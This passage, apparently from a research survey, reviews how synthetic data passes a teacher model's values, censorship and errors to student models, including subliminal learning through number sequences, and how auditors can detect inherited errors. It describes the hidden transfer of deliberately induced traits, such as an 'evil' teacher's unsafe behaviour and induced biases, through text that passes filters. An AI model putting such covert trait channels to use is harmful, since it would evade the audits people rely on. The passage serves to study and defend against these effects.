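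WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking sides. But the two collections also contain different questions, and Bhatia and colleagues did not measure the teachers' positions, so their results do not show how much of the difference came from the teachers.

A student's position on a topic can change even if its training text never mentions that topic. In another experiment by Graham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 200 economics questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The answers were factually defensible and named no parties or politicians. GPT-4.1 models trained on the right-leaning or left-leaning answers shifted toward the leaning of their training answers on most other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment. Putting five of the training examples in an unmodified model's prompt caused a smaller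 shift in the same direction.

Graham and colleagues also used leading questions to invite extreme views and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Model | Far-right questions | Far-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The model trained on right-leaning text became more extreme on both sets of questions, so part of the change was a general willingness to agree with extreme views. The prompts told Claude which economic stance to take, so the experiment does not show how Claude's own politics would affect a student model.

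The most direct measurement of political positions passing from teacher to student comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. A model's agreement score is

Agr = n₁/(n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of its answers that match each group's majority. A score of 0.5 means that the model favours neither group.

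Liu and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favour one or the other of a pair of groups. These teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three tests, which covered common sense, academic knowledge and school mathematics and did not ask for opinions. The researchers trained three smaller models from different families on the answers. Students of opposing teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers for every student model, test and pair of groups. They also differed on survey questions absent from the teachers' opinion training.

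Teachers with opposite leanings serve as controls for each other, so a general side effect of distillation cannot explain the result. However, the researchers trained clear leanings into these teachers, and an ordinary teacher may pass on less.

While preparing these models, Liu and colleagues also found that training can exaggerate a majority opinion. They varied one group's share of the opinions in the training text from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. On questions that the text covered, models favoured the majority group by more than its share. Greedy decoding alone would have this effect, but the exaggeration remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities. It was smaller when the models reasoned before answering.

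Developers could remove a learned political leaning by fine-tuning the model again on a balanced mix of opinions. Training it to prefer one answer in a pair over the other was less effective, and removed a strong leaning only when a clear majority of the preferred answers came from the opposing group. Scores on social-bias tests did not consistently change with political leaning, so those tests could miss an inherited leaning.

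Using several teachers might not balance their political leanings. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), and seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, had a slightly conservative average that was not significantly different from zero.

### Inherited refusals and censorship

DeepSeek trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1, so these models can be used to test whether censorship passes to students. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts, mostly about China, that R1 censored but that models from other developers did not treat as unsafe. The six students refused or gave a stock answer to only 0.15% to 0.30% of these prompts.

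Another experiment in *R1dacted* suggests that the students inherited so little because their training text contained few censored answers. The researchers added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture. With ten censored answers, the student censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. With ten identical refusals, it censored 98.5%. Thirty examples were only 3% of the training set but presumably all of its text on Taiwan. The censorship also spread to other subjects that R1 censors, while scores in mathematics and science changed little.

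R1's official students may consistently refuse particular subjects even though their overall rate is low. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama student of R1 refused topics sensitive to the Chinese government that the original Llama model would discuss.

Students do not always pick up a teacher's refusals. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but its student did not start refusing harmless requests. The method was designed to limit the teacher's influence to safety, so a student trained on the text of those refusals might have behaved differently.

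Distillation can also make a student less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found this effect after distillation on harmless tasks. The result fits Shimabucoro and colleagues' explanation of why their students became more toxic. Refusal tests may miss other changes in values, however. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used a teacher's ordinary science answers to make students more willing to accept a risk of harm to people, but found no consistent change in how often the students refused harmful requests.

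### Teaching values on purpose

Some developers use generated text to teach a model principles they have chosen, often set out in a document called a constitution. In the usual method, described in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the developer divides the document into separate values and has a model write many texts that each reinforce some of them. The texts vary in format and setting but must not contradict each other.

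*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) adds a stage of questions and answers. Claude Opus 4.8 writes questions that fall under one of the constitution's rules, and gpt-oss-20b answers them with the constitution in its instructions. The researchers keep only answers and reasoning that are consistent with the constitution. They then remove the constitution from the training examples so that the model learns to follow it even when it isn't in the instructions.

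Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that training Claude on documents about its constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably improved its behaviour in tests that looked very different from the training text. Training on examples that resembled one test improved results on that test but not on separate automated audits. Teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others worked better than demonstrations alone.

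Training passes on values in the same way whether or not anyone intends it to. A developer who teaches values deliberately has written them down, and can check the corpus and the student against that document. But if a generator of medical training data always ranks a longer life above a more comfortable one, the developer may have no written policy on this and no reason to test for it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) warns that generators could embed their values in training data without developers realising.

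A corpus written to teach chosen principles can also contain other values. A constitution might require respect for patients' wishes without specifying who the patients are or what they want, so the generator supplies those details. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote one corpus from Anthropic's constitution and a control corpus from a fictional handbook on careful work, which had a similar structure and tone but no ethical content. Differences between students of the two corpora can therefore be attributed mainly to the constitution. However, the comparison cannot reveal values that Claude adds to everything it writes, because they would be in both corpora. Measuring those values would require another corpus based on the same constitution but written by a different model.

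## Traits passed on by text that does not mention them

A student can acquire a teacher's preference from text that contains no visible trace of it, an effect called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers use a system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) to tell a teacher that it loves cats, for example. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard every answer that contains anything but numbers. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers, without the teacher's prompt, and ask it in 50 different wordings to name its favourite animal.

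Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. Later studies have reproduced it, with very uneven results. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. One student named the cat in 87% of its answers, while another, trained on the same sequences by a different method, did so in 3%.

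Traits other than animal preferences can also pass to students. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions reached students in seven of eight models, with shifts from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had learned to count letters in a text, and training a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated everyday instructions raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

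### How numbers could carry a preference

One explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe a proof by Cloud and colleagues that, under certain conditions, imitating such a teacher on any data moves the student in the teacher's direction. The argument is short if the student minimises squared error. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small change δ. Their outputs on some input then differ by about Jδ, where J is a matrix giving the sensitivity of each output to each parameter. One training step changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

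δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap cannot be negative, whether the input is a list of numbers or a story about cats. If the student starts from different weights, its J differs from the teacher's, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The proof covers a single small step, but an experiment with a small image classifier suggests that the effect can build up over many steps. The student in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) learned to match extra outputs of its teacher that were unrelated to recognising digits. It classified 55% of handwritten digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. About 78% of its training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine similarity between the training step and the direction that would improve digit recognition was 0.0075, where 0 means that the two directions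 are unrelated and 1 that they are identical.

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed a more specific mechanism. A model's internal state has a few thousand dimensions, but its vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the model cannot represent every token independently. Some unrelated tokens become entangled, meaning that raising the probability of one also raises the other's. A teacher that favours "owl" would write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" would come to favour "owl". When Zur and colleagues told a Qwen model that it loved the number 23, the probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%.

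Entanglement is probably only part of the explanation. Preventing the teacher from using tokens with a probability below 5% reduced the transfer of an owl preference from 60% to about 28%. Schrodi and colleagues later found that transfer continued even when they excluded entangled tokens from training. They attributed this transfer to divergence tokens, which occur at the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. For example, a cat-loving teacher might continue a list with 412 where an owl-loving one would write 418. Thousands of these choices together are consistent with far fewer preferences than a single choice is.

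These accounts locate the signal in the text but do not explain how it changes the student's preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. The student learns a similar vector because it helps predict the numbers the teacher wrote. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote those numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, and undoing the corresponding change in the student removed more than half of the acquired preference.

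A steering vector has side effects on unrelated outputs, and these side effects differ between models. This would explain why numbers written by one model usually have little effect on another. The steering-vector account fits the letter-counting skill less well, since the best vector in *Beyond Owls* raised accuracy only to 48.8%, while the student reached 59.8%.

### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA replaces it with

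W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, called the rank, and α is a scaling factor. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, whereas LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. A higher rank lets the add-on change the model in more independent directions.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained student models on 10,000 examples using LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. The teacher's preferences transferred weakly at low and high ranks and most strongly in between, with a peak at rank 8 for a cat preference and rank 64 for an eagle preference. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer.

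Transfer also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. The untrained Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The table shows how often students named the wolf at different ranks. The Qwen and ChatGPT prompts differ only in the name and maker they give the model.

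| LoRA rank | Trained and tested with the Qwen prompt | Trained with the Qwen prompt, tested with an empty one | Trained and tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% | 61.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% | 97.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% | 95.7% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% | 36.0% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 17.9% |

Activating the add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt reproduced most of the effect for cats and eagles. The students had apparently learned to associate the preference with a word that was present throughout training. The table also shows that changing the name in the prompt moved the peak from rank 32 to rank 8, which is a reason to doubt that any particular rank is special.

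Feng and colleagues showed that transfer was weak at the low-rank end of the inverted U because every rank had been trained with the same learning rate, and low ranks needed a higher one in this setup. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as rank increased. Blank and colleagues had found that preferences for some animals, including rabbits and frogs, did not transfer in the same Qwen model, but preferences for both transferred strongly at rank 1 with a suitable learning rate.

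Transfer did fail at high ranks and under full fine-tuning with 10,000 examples, but it succeeded with more data. With 500,000 different sequences, the cat preference transferred strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. A student of an owl-loving teacher, fully fine-tuned on a million sequences, showed the preference in 86% of its answers. Repeating the same 10,000 sequences up to 40 times was much less effective than adding new ones.

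Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with much freedom and little data can memorise the sequences, while a more constrained student has to find a simpler solution, such as adopting the preference. In support of this, a rank-128 student trained on 10,000 examples never named the cat, but did so in about 80% of its answers when training penalised large weights in the add-on. Developers sometimes use such penalties to limit unwanted changes during fine-tuning, but here the penalty led the student to adopt the preference.

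Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning, in three models. Their main experiments used 10,000 examples, so this is compatible with Feng and colleagues' finding. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect persisted at rank 256 with 100,000 sequences and appeared in fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher. Tang and colleagues found transfer under full fine-tuning in a model with only 160 million parameters. These results contradict Nief and colleagues' conclusion that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, although their measurements largely hold.

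The role of the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates, is less settled. Blank and colleagues found that transfer required an optimiser that scales each parameter's updates separately. Tang and colleagues achieved transfer with plain gradient descent at much higher learning rates. Feng and colleagues did too, but they also needed more varied data.

Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that produced the most transfer, so those results show how much transfer is possible, not how much a developer should expect. When they chose the rates at which students best predicted unseen number sequences, as a developer might, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs transferred little at any rank.

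### Teachers and students with different starting weights

Tang and colleagues tested what a teacher and student must have in common for a trait to pass between them. They used Pythia, a family of small open models with versions that differ in their starting weights or in the order of their pretraining data. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on numbers the teachers wrote. They trained control students on numbers written by models without the preference. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the median increase in those cases.

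| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, but in Pythia they made it much stronger. They mattered less in OLMo, where students with the same starting weights as the teacher but a different pretraining corpus had a median increase of 2.1 points, compared with 3.4 for students with different weights and the same corpus. The runs covered many training settings, so the percentages do not estimate how often transfer would happen in practice. The strongest transfer between different Pythia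 models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

Larger models show a similar gap. Feng and colleagues used LoRA to train a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

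Tang and colleagues also compared versions of the same model saved at different stages of pretraining. When the teacher and student came from the same stage, transfer through numbers was weak at first and rose sharply late in pretraining. The ability to pass on a preference developed separately from the ability to acquire one. A version saved after 85,000 steps was an effective teacher for later versions but a poor student. So a developer who finds no transfer to one student cannot assume that the same text is harmless to another.

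The signal may also differ between models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no relation to the prompt or to each other. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier researchers found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the effect in larger chat models. So frequencies alone may be enough to transfer a trait in some small models, as in the simplest version of the entangled-token account, while other models depend more on the order and context of the numbers.

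On-policy distillation with reverse KL did not prevent subliminal learning, although it kept most students in *ErrOPD* from learning rare errors. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, all of which used LoRA. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities, which cover even animal names that never appear in the text, so filtering the text cannot remove everything the student learns from.

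### More data makes the trait more specific

A student trained on few examples may pick up a trait that only resembles its teacher's. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, found that a tiger-loving teacher could produce a lion-loving student. Compared with students trained on a clean teacher's text, students given 1,000 examples showed the largest increase in preference for their teacher's favorite animal in only two of 16 cases, but with 40,000 examples they did so in 14. The result was similar when the total amount of training stayed fixed and only the number of different examples varied. All the main experiments used LoRA, so they do not show how much data full fine-tuning would need.

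The same study also tested a teacher prompted to be evil. Model judges rated 10.7% of its students' answers unsafe when the students were trained on 10,000 examples and 33.7% when they were trained on 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. Human judges gave similar figures. A small pilot corpus could therefore seem safe even if the full corpus was not.

An audit that checks students only for the teacher's exact trait can also miss a related trait they have picked up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes acquired a similar trait more strongly than the teacher's own. Nief and colleagues found that some students of a teacher with a preference for wolves named the wolverine as their favorite animal.

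### Ten successive students

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a hidden preference survives when each student becomes the next teacher. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on 90 answers that named the owl, trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the fine-tuned model generated, and repeated this for ten generations. Every step used LoRA at rank 16. The first teacher mentioned owls in all its answers to questions about animals, the first student in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. After the large first drop, each student kept on average about 90% of its predecessor's rate.

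With an empty system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their internal activations were still shifted toward those of the owl-loving teachers on every test question. When Vo and colleagues added a tenth student's shift to the original model's activations, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, even with an empty system prompt. The student therefore still had the preference, although ordinary questions no longer revealed it. Nief and colleagues likewise found that a different prompt can hide an acquired trait.

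The experiment followed only three chains, and the researchers chose two of them because their first teachers produced many usable number sequences. One chain lost the preference after a teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers, which left its student with little to train on. The results show that a trait can last for ten generations, but not how often this happens. The experiment did not test full fine-tuning.

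### Ordinary domain corpora

A medical or legal corpus consists of prose, which gives a teacher more ways to convey a preference than numbers do. Feng and colleagues used a published corpus of everyday answers from a teacher that favoured Catholicism. A model judge had already removed answers it flagged as revealing this preference. About one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence", and a newer judge rejected about half of a sample of these. With rank-1 LoRA, students trained on a new corpus filtered by the newer judge named Catholicism about half as often. Some apparently hidden transfer may therefore come from faint hints that a better filter could catch, which would also help explain why it crosses between model families more easily in prose than in numbers. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that social biases deliberately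 induced in a teacher also reached students through innocuous text, in some cases across model families.

Even a better content filter could not guarantee that a trait is removed, because these filters check one document at a time. The number experiments show that a preference can lie in small shifts across thousands of unobjectionable documents. Grounded generation may not prevent transfer either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work found transfer even through faithful paraphrases. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing methods of preventing transfer at the training stage require developers to know the trait in advance.

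How large the effect is in normal training remains uncertain. Researchers deliberately gave teachers one strong trait, often tested students under the same prompt as in training, and in some cases tuned the settings to maximise transfer. In practice, the teacher is often much larger than the student, so the two cannot share starting weights. Mixing in other data also weakens the effect. But other common practices could make transfer more likely. Many developers use LoRA, some retrain a model on its own output, and a corpus such as *MedPsy*'s 10.2 million answers is far larger than any in these experiments. Full fine-tuning can also transfer a trait without a huge corpus. When Feng and colleagues repeated the letter-counting experiment with 11,000 everyday answers, fully fine-tuned students gained about half as much accuracy as LoRA students, with both gains measured against students of a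 clean teacher.

There is no reliable way to predict which traits will transfer, according to the blog post *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*. In most domain corpora, the teacher's values and errors probably reach the student mainly through what the text openly states. Transfer through text that does not mention a trait matters most after filtering. For example, a developer might delete every passage that ranks a longer life above a more comfortable one and still train a student that advises people to choose the longer life.

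## How to find inherited errors

Developers can find openly stated errors by reading the synthetic corpus, but they have to test the student model to find hidden preferences or mistakes that appear only after training.

### How many documents to read

If a share p of documents contains an error, the chance that n randomly chosen documents contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Experts who read 300 documents and find no errors can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of documents contain one. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in one document in 10,000, they would have to read about 30,000.

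An error in one document in 10,000 can still do harm. It would appear about 1,000 times in the 10.2 million answers in *MedPsy*, and those could be most of the text on a particular drug. When errors are concentrated like this, searching by subject is far more efficient than random sampling, but the auditor has to know which drug to check. If one document in 5,000 gives the drug's dose and half of those get it wrong, the auditor has a 97% chance of seeing the mistake after reading five of the documents that give the dose.

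The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every error. If they notice only a share s, the required sample grows to 3/(sp). *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) describes a medical corpus of 534,000 examples for which gpt-oss-120b wrote all the answers and most of the questions. A clinician read 60 items from an early version and rejected ten (16.7%, 95% confidence interval 9% to 28%). After improving the pipeline, the team had two other models check 200 items from each part of the corpus. These models flagged about a tenth of the items, but detected only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. Those numbers are too small to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the rate is one half, finding the one-in-10,000 error would take 60,000 documents.

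Experts can check a whole corpus if a developer has enough of them. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), 160 physicians reviewed 362,130 candidate examples in two months and kept 311,088. At least two clinicians approved each example that was kept, which comes to nearly 3,900 approvals per physician.

### Risk-weighted samples

Auditors find more errors per hour if they focus on documents likely to contain them. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked English translations of Pali texts by risk. A panel of models found major errors in 28.0% of the 500 riskiest passages, compared with an estimated 2.9% of the whole corpus. But reviewing the riskiest fifth would catch only about 40% of the major errors, so auditors can't ignore the rest.

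The raw error rate in a risk-weighted sample overstates the rate in the corpus. To correct for this, auditors draw a random sample from each risk group and weight the results by the size of the group:

e = Σⱼ (Nⱼ/N)eⱼ

Here Nⱼ is the number of documents in group j, N is the total and eⱼ is the error rate in that group's sample. Suppose 5% of documents are high-risk, and samples of 200 from each group show errors in 20% of the high-risk documents and 1% of the others. The estimated corpus error rate is then 1.95%, although 10.5% of the sampled documents contain errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that this method works even with poorly calibrated risk scores, because it depends only on random sampling within each group.

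When a model replaces the experts, its false alarms can greatly inflate the measured error rate. If a share e of documents contain errors, and the model catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of correct documents, it will flag er + (1 − e)f of the corpus. With e = 1%, r = 90% and f = 5%, that is 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that false alarms distort the estimate more than missed cases do when the problem is rare. Experts can estimate r and f by checking a random subsample, and the true rate is then (flagged share − f)/(r − f).

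### Comparison with a reference

In grounded generation, auditors can compare each document with its source. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had small open models rewrite hospital notes. For a sample of notes, Gemini 2.5 split both versions into single claims and compared them. The originals supported 90% of the claims in Llama's rewrites and 97% of those in Mistral's. The models most often misinterpreted the clinical context, but they also confused dates and mistook blood pressure values for breathing rates.

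Llama's rewrites kept 59% of the claims in the originals, and only 31% when the notes were longer than 2,000 words. This loss was a larger problem, and checking only the claims in the rewrites would have missed it. Splitting the notes into short pieces before rewriting raised the share of claims kept from long notes to 79%, but the share of supported claims fell from 90% to 87% because the model no longer had the full context.

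These omissions mattered for some tasks. Models trained and tested on rewritten notes predicted deaths in hospital about as well as models trained and tested on the originals. But they scored 4% to 10% lower at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on details, when the generator had rewritten whole notes at once.

### Checks by disagreement

For closed-book text, developers can ask several unrelated models the question each document answers and send any conflicts to experts. In *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), two models assessed 200 potentially risky combinations of skills for AI agents and agreed on 159. A human reviewer upheld all 159 verdicts, so an expert would have needed to decide only the other 41. By the 3/n rule, up to about 2% of such agreements could still be wrong.

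Disagreement between models is also a good way to find errors. In *COMED* (2026), other models strongly disagreed with a first model's answer on 11% to 31% of questions. In about two thirds of those cases, the first model was confidently wrong.

Agreement between models is less informative than disagreement, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

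The same problem appears in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%, so sending every question the models disagreed on to a lawyer would have missed far fewer errors than taking a vote. However, 15 models disagree often, so the lawyer would have many more questions to review.

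Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10%, both accept 1% when their errors are independent and 3.7% when the correlation is 0.3.

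Choosing models from different families may help very little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one method, the correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was almost the same, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With the other method, that share was slightly higher across families. The models' individual error rates varied enough to outweigh the difference in correlation.

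The same study proposes a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Testers ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the test misses the error if both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers don't contradict each other. A student that learned a misconception from a consistent teacher would probably answer this way.

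### Tests for a common cause

Shared mistakes can also be evidence that a student learned from a particular teacher's text. Suppose a teacher and a student each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, their errors are independent, and each chooses evenly among the three wrong options. They will give the same wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓ = 0.33% of questions. If they do so on 3%, their errors very probably have a common cause.

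That cause could be difficult questions. Suppose a fifth of the questions are hard, and each model independently gets half of those wrong and all the others right. Each model is still wrong on 10% overall, but both are now wrong on 5%. If they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, as pairs on Kim and colleagues' second leaderboard did on average, they give the same wrong answer on 3% of questions. Question difficulty can therefore account for the whole result without any inheritance.

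Both models may also have learned a misconception from the same human text. Or the answer key may be wrong, in which case every model that knows the right answer appears to make the same mistake. An automated audit in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) flagged 26.6% of the 1,047 answers in a test of clinical calculations as probable errors.

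Models' wrong answers can also match by chance because the models favour certain answer positions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions while keeping the number of times the model chose each option. Comparing the real overlap with the shuffled overlap suggested that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share some errors, but the test had only 46 questions.

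Sometimes two models' wrong answers overlap too much for the difficulty of the questions to be a likely explanation. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public link between the two. We cannot tell from this figure whether one model learned from the other or both had a common origin.

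A student and its teacher can also share few errors beyond those expected by chance. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student failed on 57.2% of 5,000 chemical reactions and its teacher, Kimi K3, failed on 42.6%. Both failed on 27.3% of the reactions, compared with the 24.3% expected if their failures were independent. These counts do not show whether the two models gave the same wrong answers, so the shared failures could still include a few inherited mistakes.

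Comparing students with control students can separate inheritance from the other explanations, because hard questions, shared pretraining data and faulty answer keys affect the controls too. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) trained its baseline students on the same prompts as the other students, but with the original answers instead of the teacher's. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used a clean teacher, the original model without the special training under study, and kept the corpus size and training settings the same.

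The table shows what such a comparison might find on 3,000 questions.

| Training text | Same wrong answer as the teacher |
|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 3.0% (90 questions) |
| A clean teacher's text | 2.2% (66 questions) |
| Original data (baseline student) | 2.0% (60 questions) |

In this example, two thirds of the shared errors would have occurred without the teacher's text. The text added one percentage point, of which 0.8 points came from the errors under study and 0.2 from other features of generated text. A difference between 90 and 60 shared errors would rarely arise by chance, but with only 300 questions the counts would be nine and six, and chance could easily explain that difference.

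Open questions make the test more sensitive, because two models are unlikely to give the same unusual wrong answer by chance. Testers should also sample several answers to each question, because greedy decoding can hide an inherited error.

### Testing on real data

A test on held-back generated documents, like the one Cook and colleagues used for medical coding, can reward a student for repeating the generator's errors. Suppose a generator labels one kind of urgent bleeding as harmless, and such cases make up 10% of all messages.

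| Student | Score on generated messages | Score on real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the generator's error | 100% | 90% |
| Gives the right answer | 90% | 100% |

A developer who chose between these students using generated messages would choose the wrong one.

*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) combines a survey of this field with 13 case studies, almost all of which tested models on generated text. In one, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 3,000 messages from patients recovering from a caesarean, with the severity of each case fixed in the prompt. A model trained on these messages classified the severity of new ones with 97.5% accuracy. GPT-4o-mini scored 98.0% without any training for the task, but it was classifying messages it had written. Neither score measures whether a midwife would agree with the labels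 or whether real patients write this way.

Only one case study measured its results on real messages. Two reviewers labelled 5,000 forum questions about medicines as critical or general, and GPT-4.1 wrote extra critical questions for training because real ones were rare. With these added, GPT-4.1's F1 score on real questions, averaged over the two categories, rose from 0.78 to 0.85. This is evidence that adding generated text to real text can help, but it does not show that a student trained only on generated text would do well. Apartsin and Aperstein say that such evidence is still largely missing.

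Real test data need reliable labels too. If the teacher labels the real messages, the test will include its errors. A supposedly real test set of hospital notes could also contain generated text if doctors drafted the notes with a model's help.

### Tracing an answer to training documents

After finding an error in a student, developers need to know which training documents caused it. They could remove one document, retrain the student and see whether its answer changes, but this would take a separate training run for every document. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining.

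The calculation starts with the gradient of the loss on the student's answer, g_q, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the answer's probability. It then finds the same kind of gradient for a training document, g_d, and compares the two:

influence = g_qᵀH⁻¹g_d

H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse corrects for how easily training can move the parameters in each direction. A large positive score means the document probably made the answer more likely. H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so all practical methods approximate it.

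Text matching takes much less compute. A common method, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the question and answer, giving more weight to rare words. It does not use the student, so it finds documents that resemble the answer whether or not they influenced the answer.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested influence methods on small models trained with and without the sentences relevant to a fact, to confirm which facts a model had learned from those sentences. Three methods then ranked the relevant sentences together with five million others, because scoring the full corpus would have taken too much computation. On average, the highest-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always state the fact itself. The paper also cites earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact reached the top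 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

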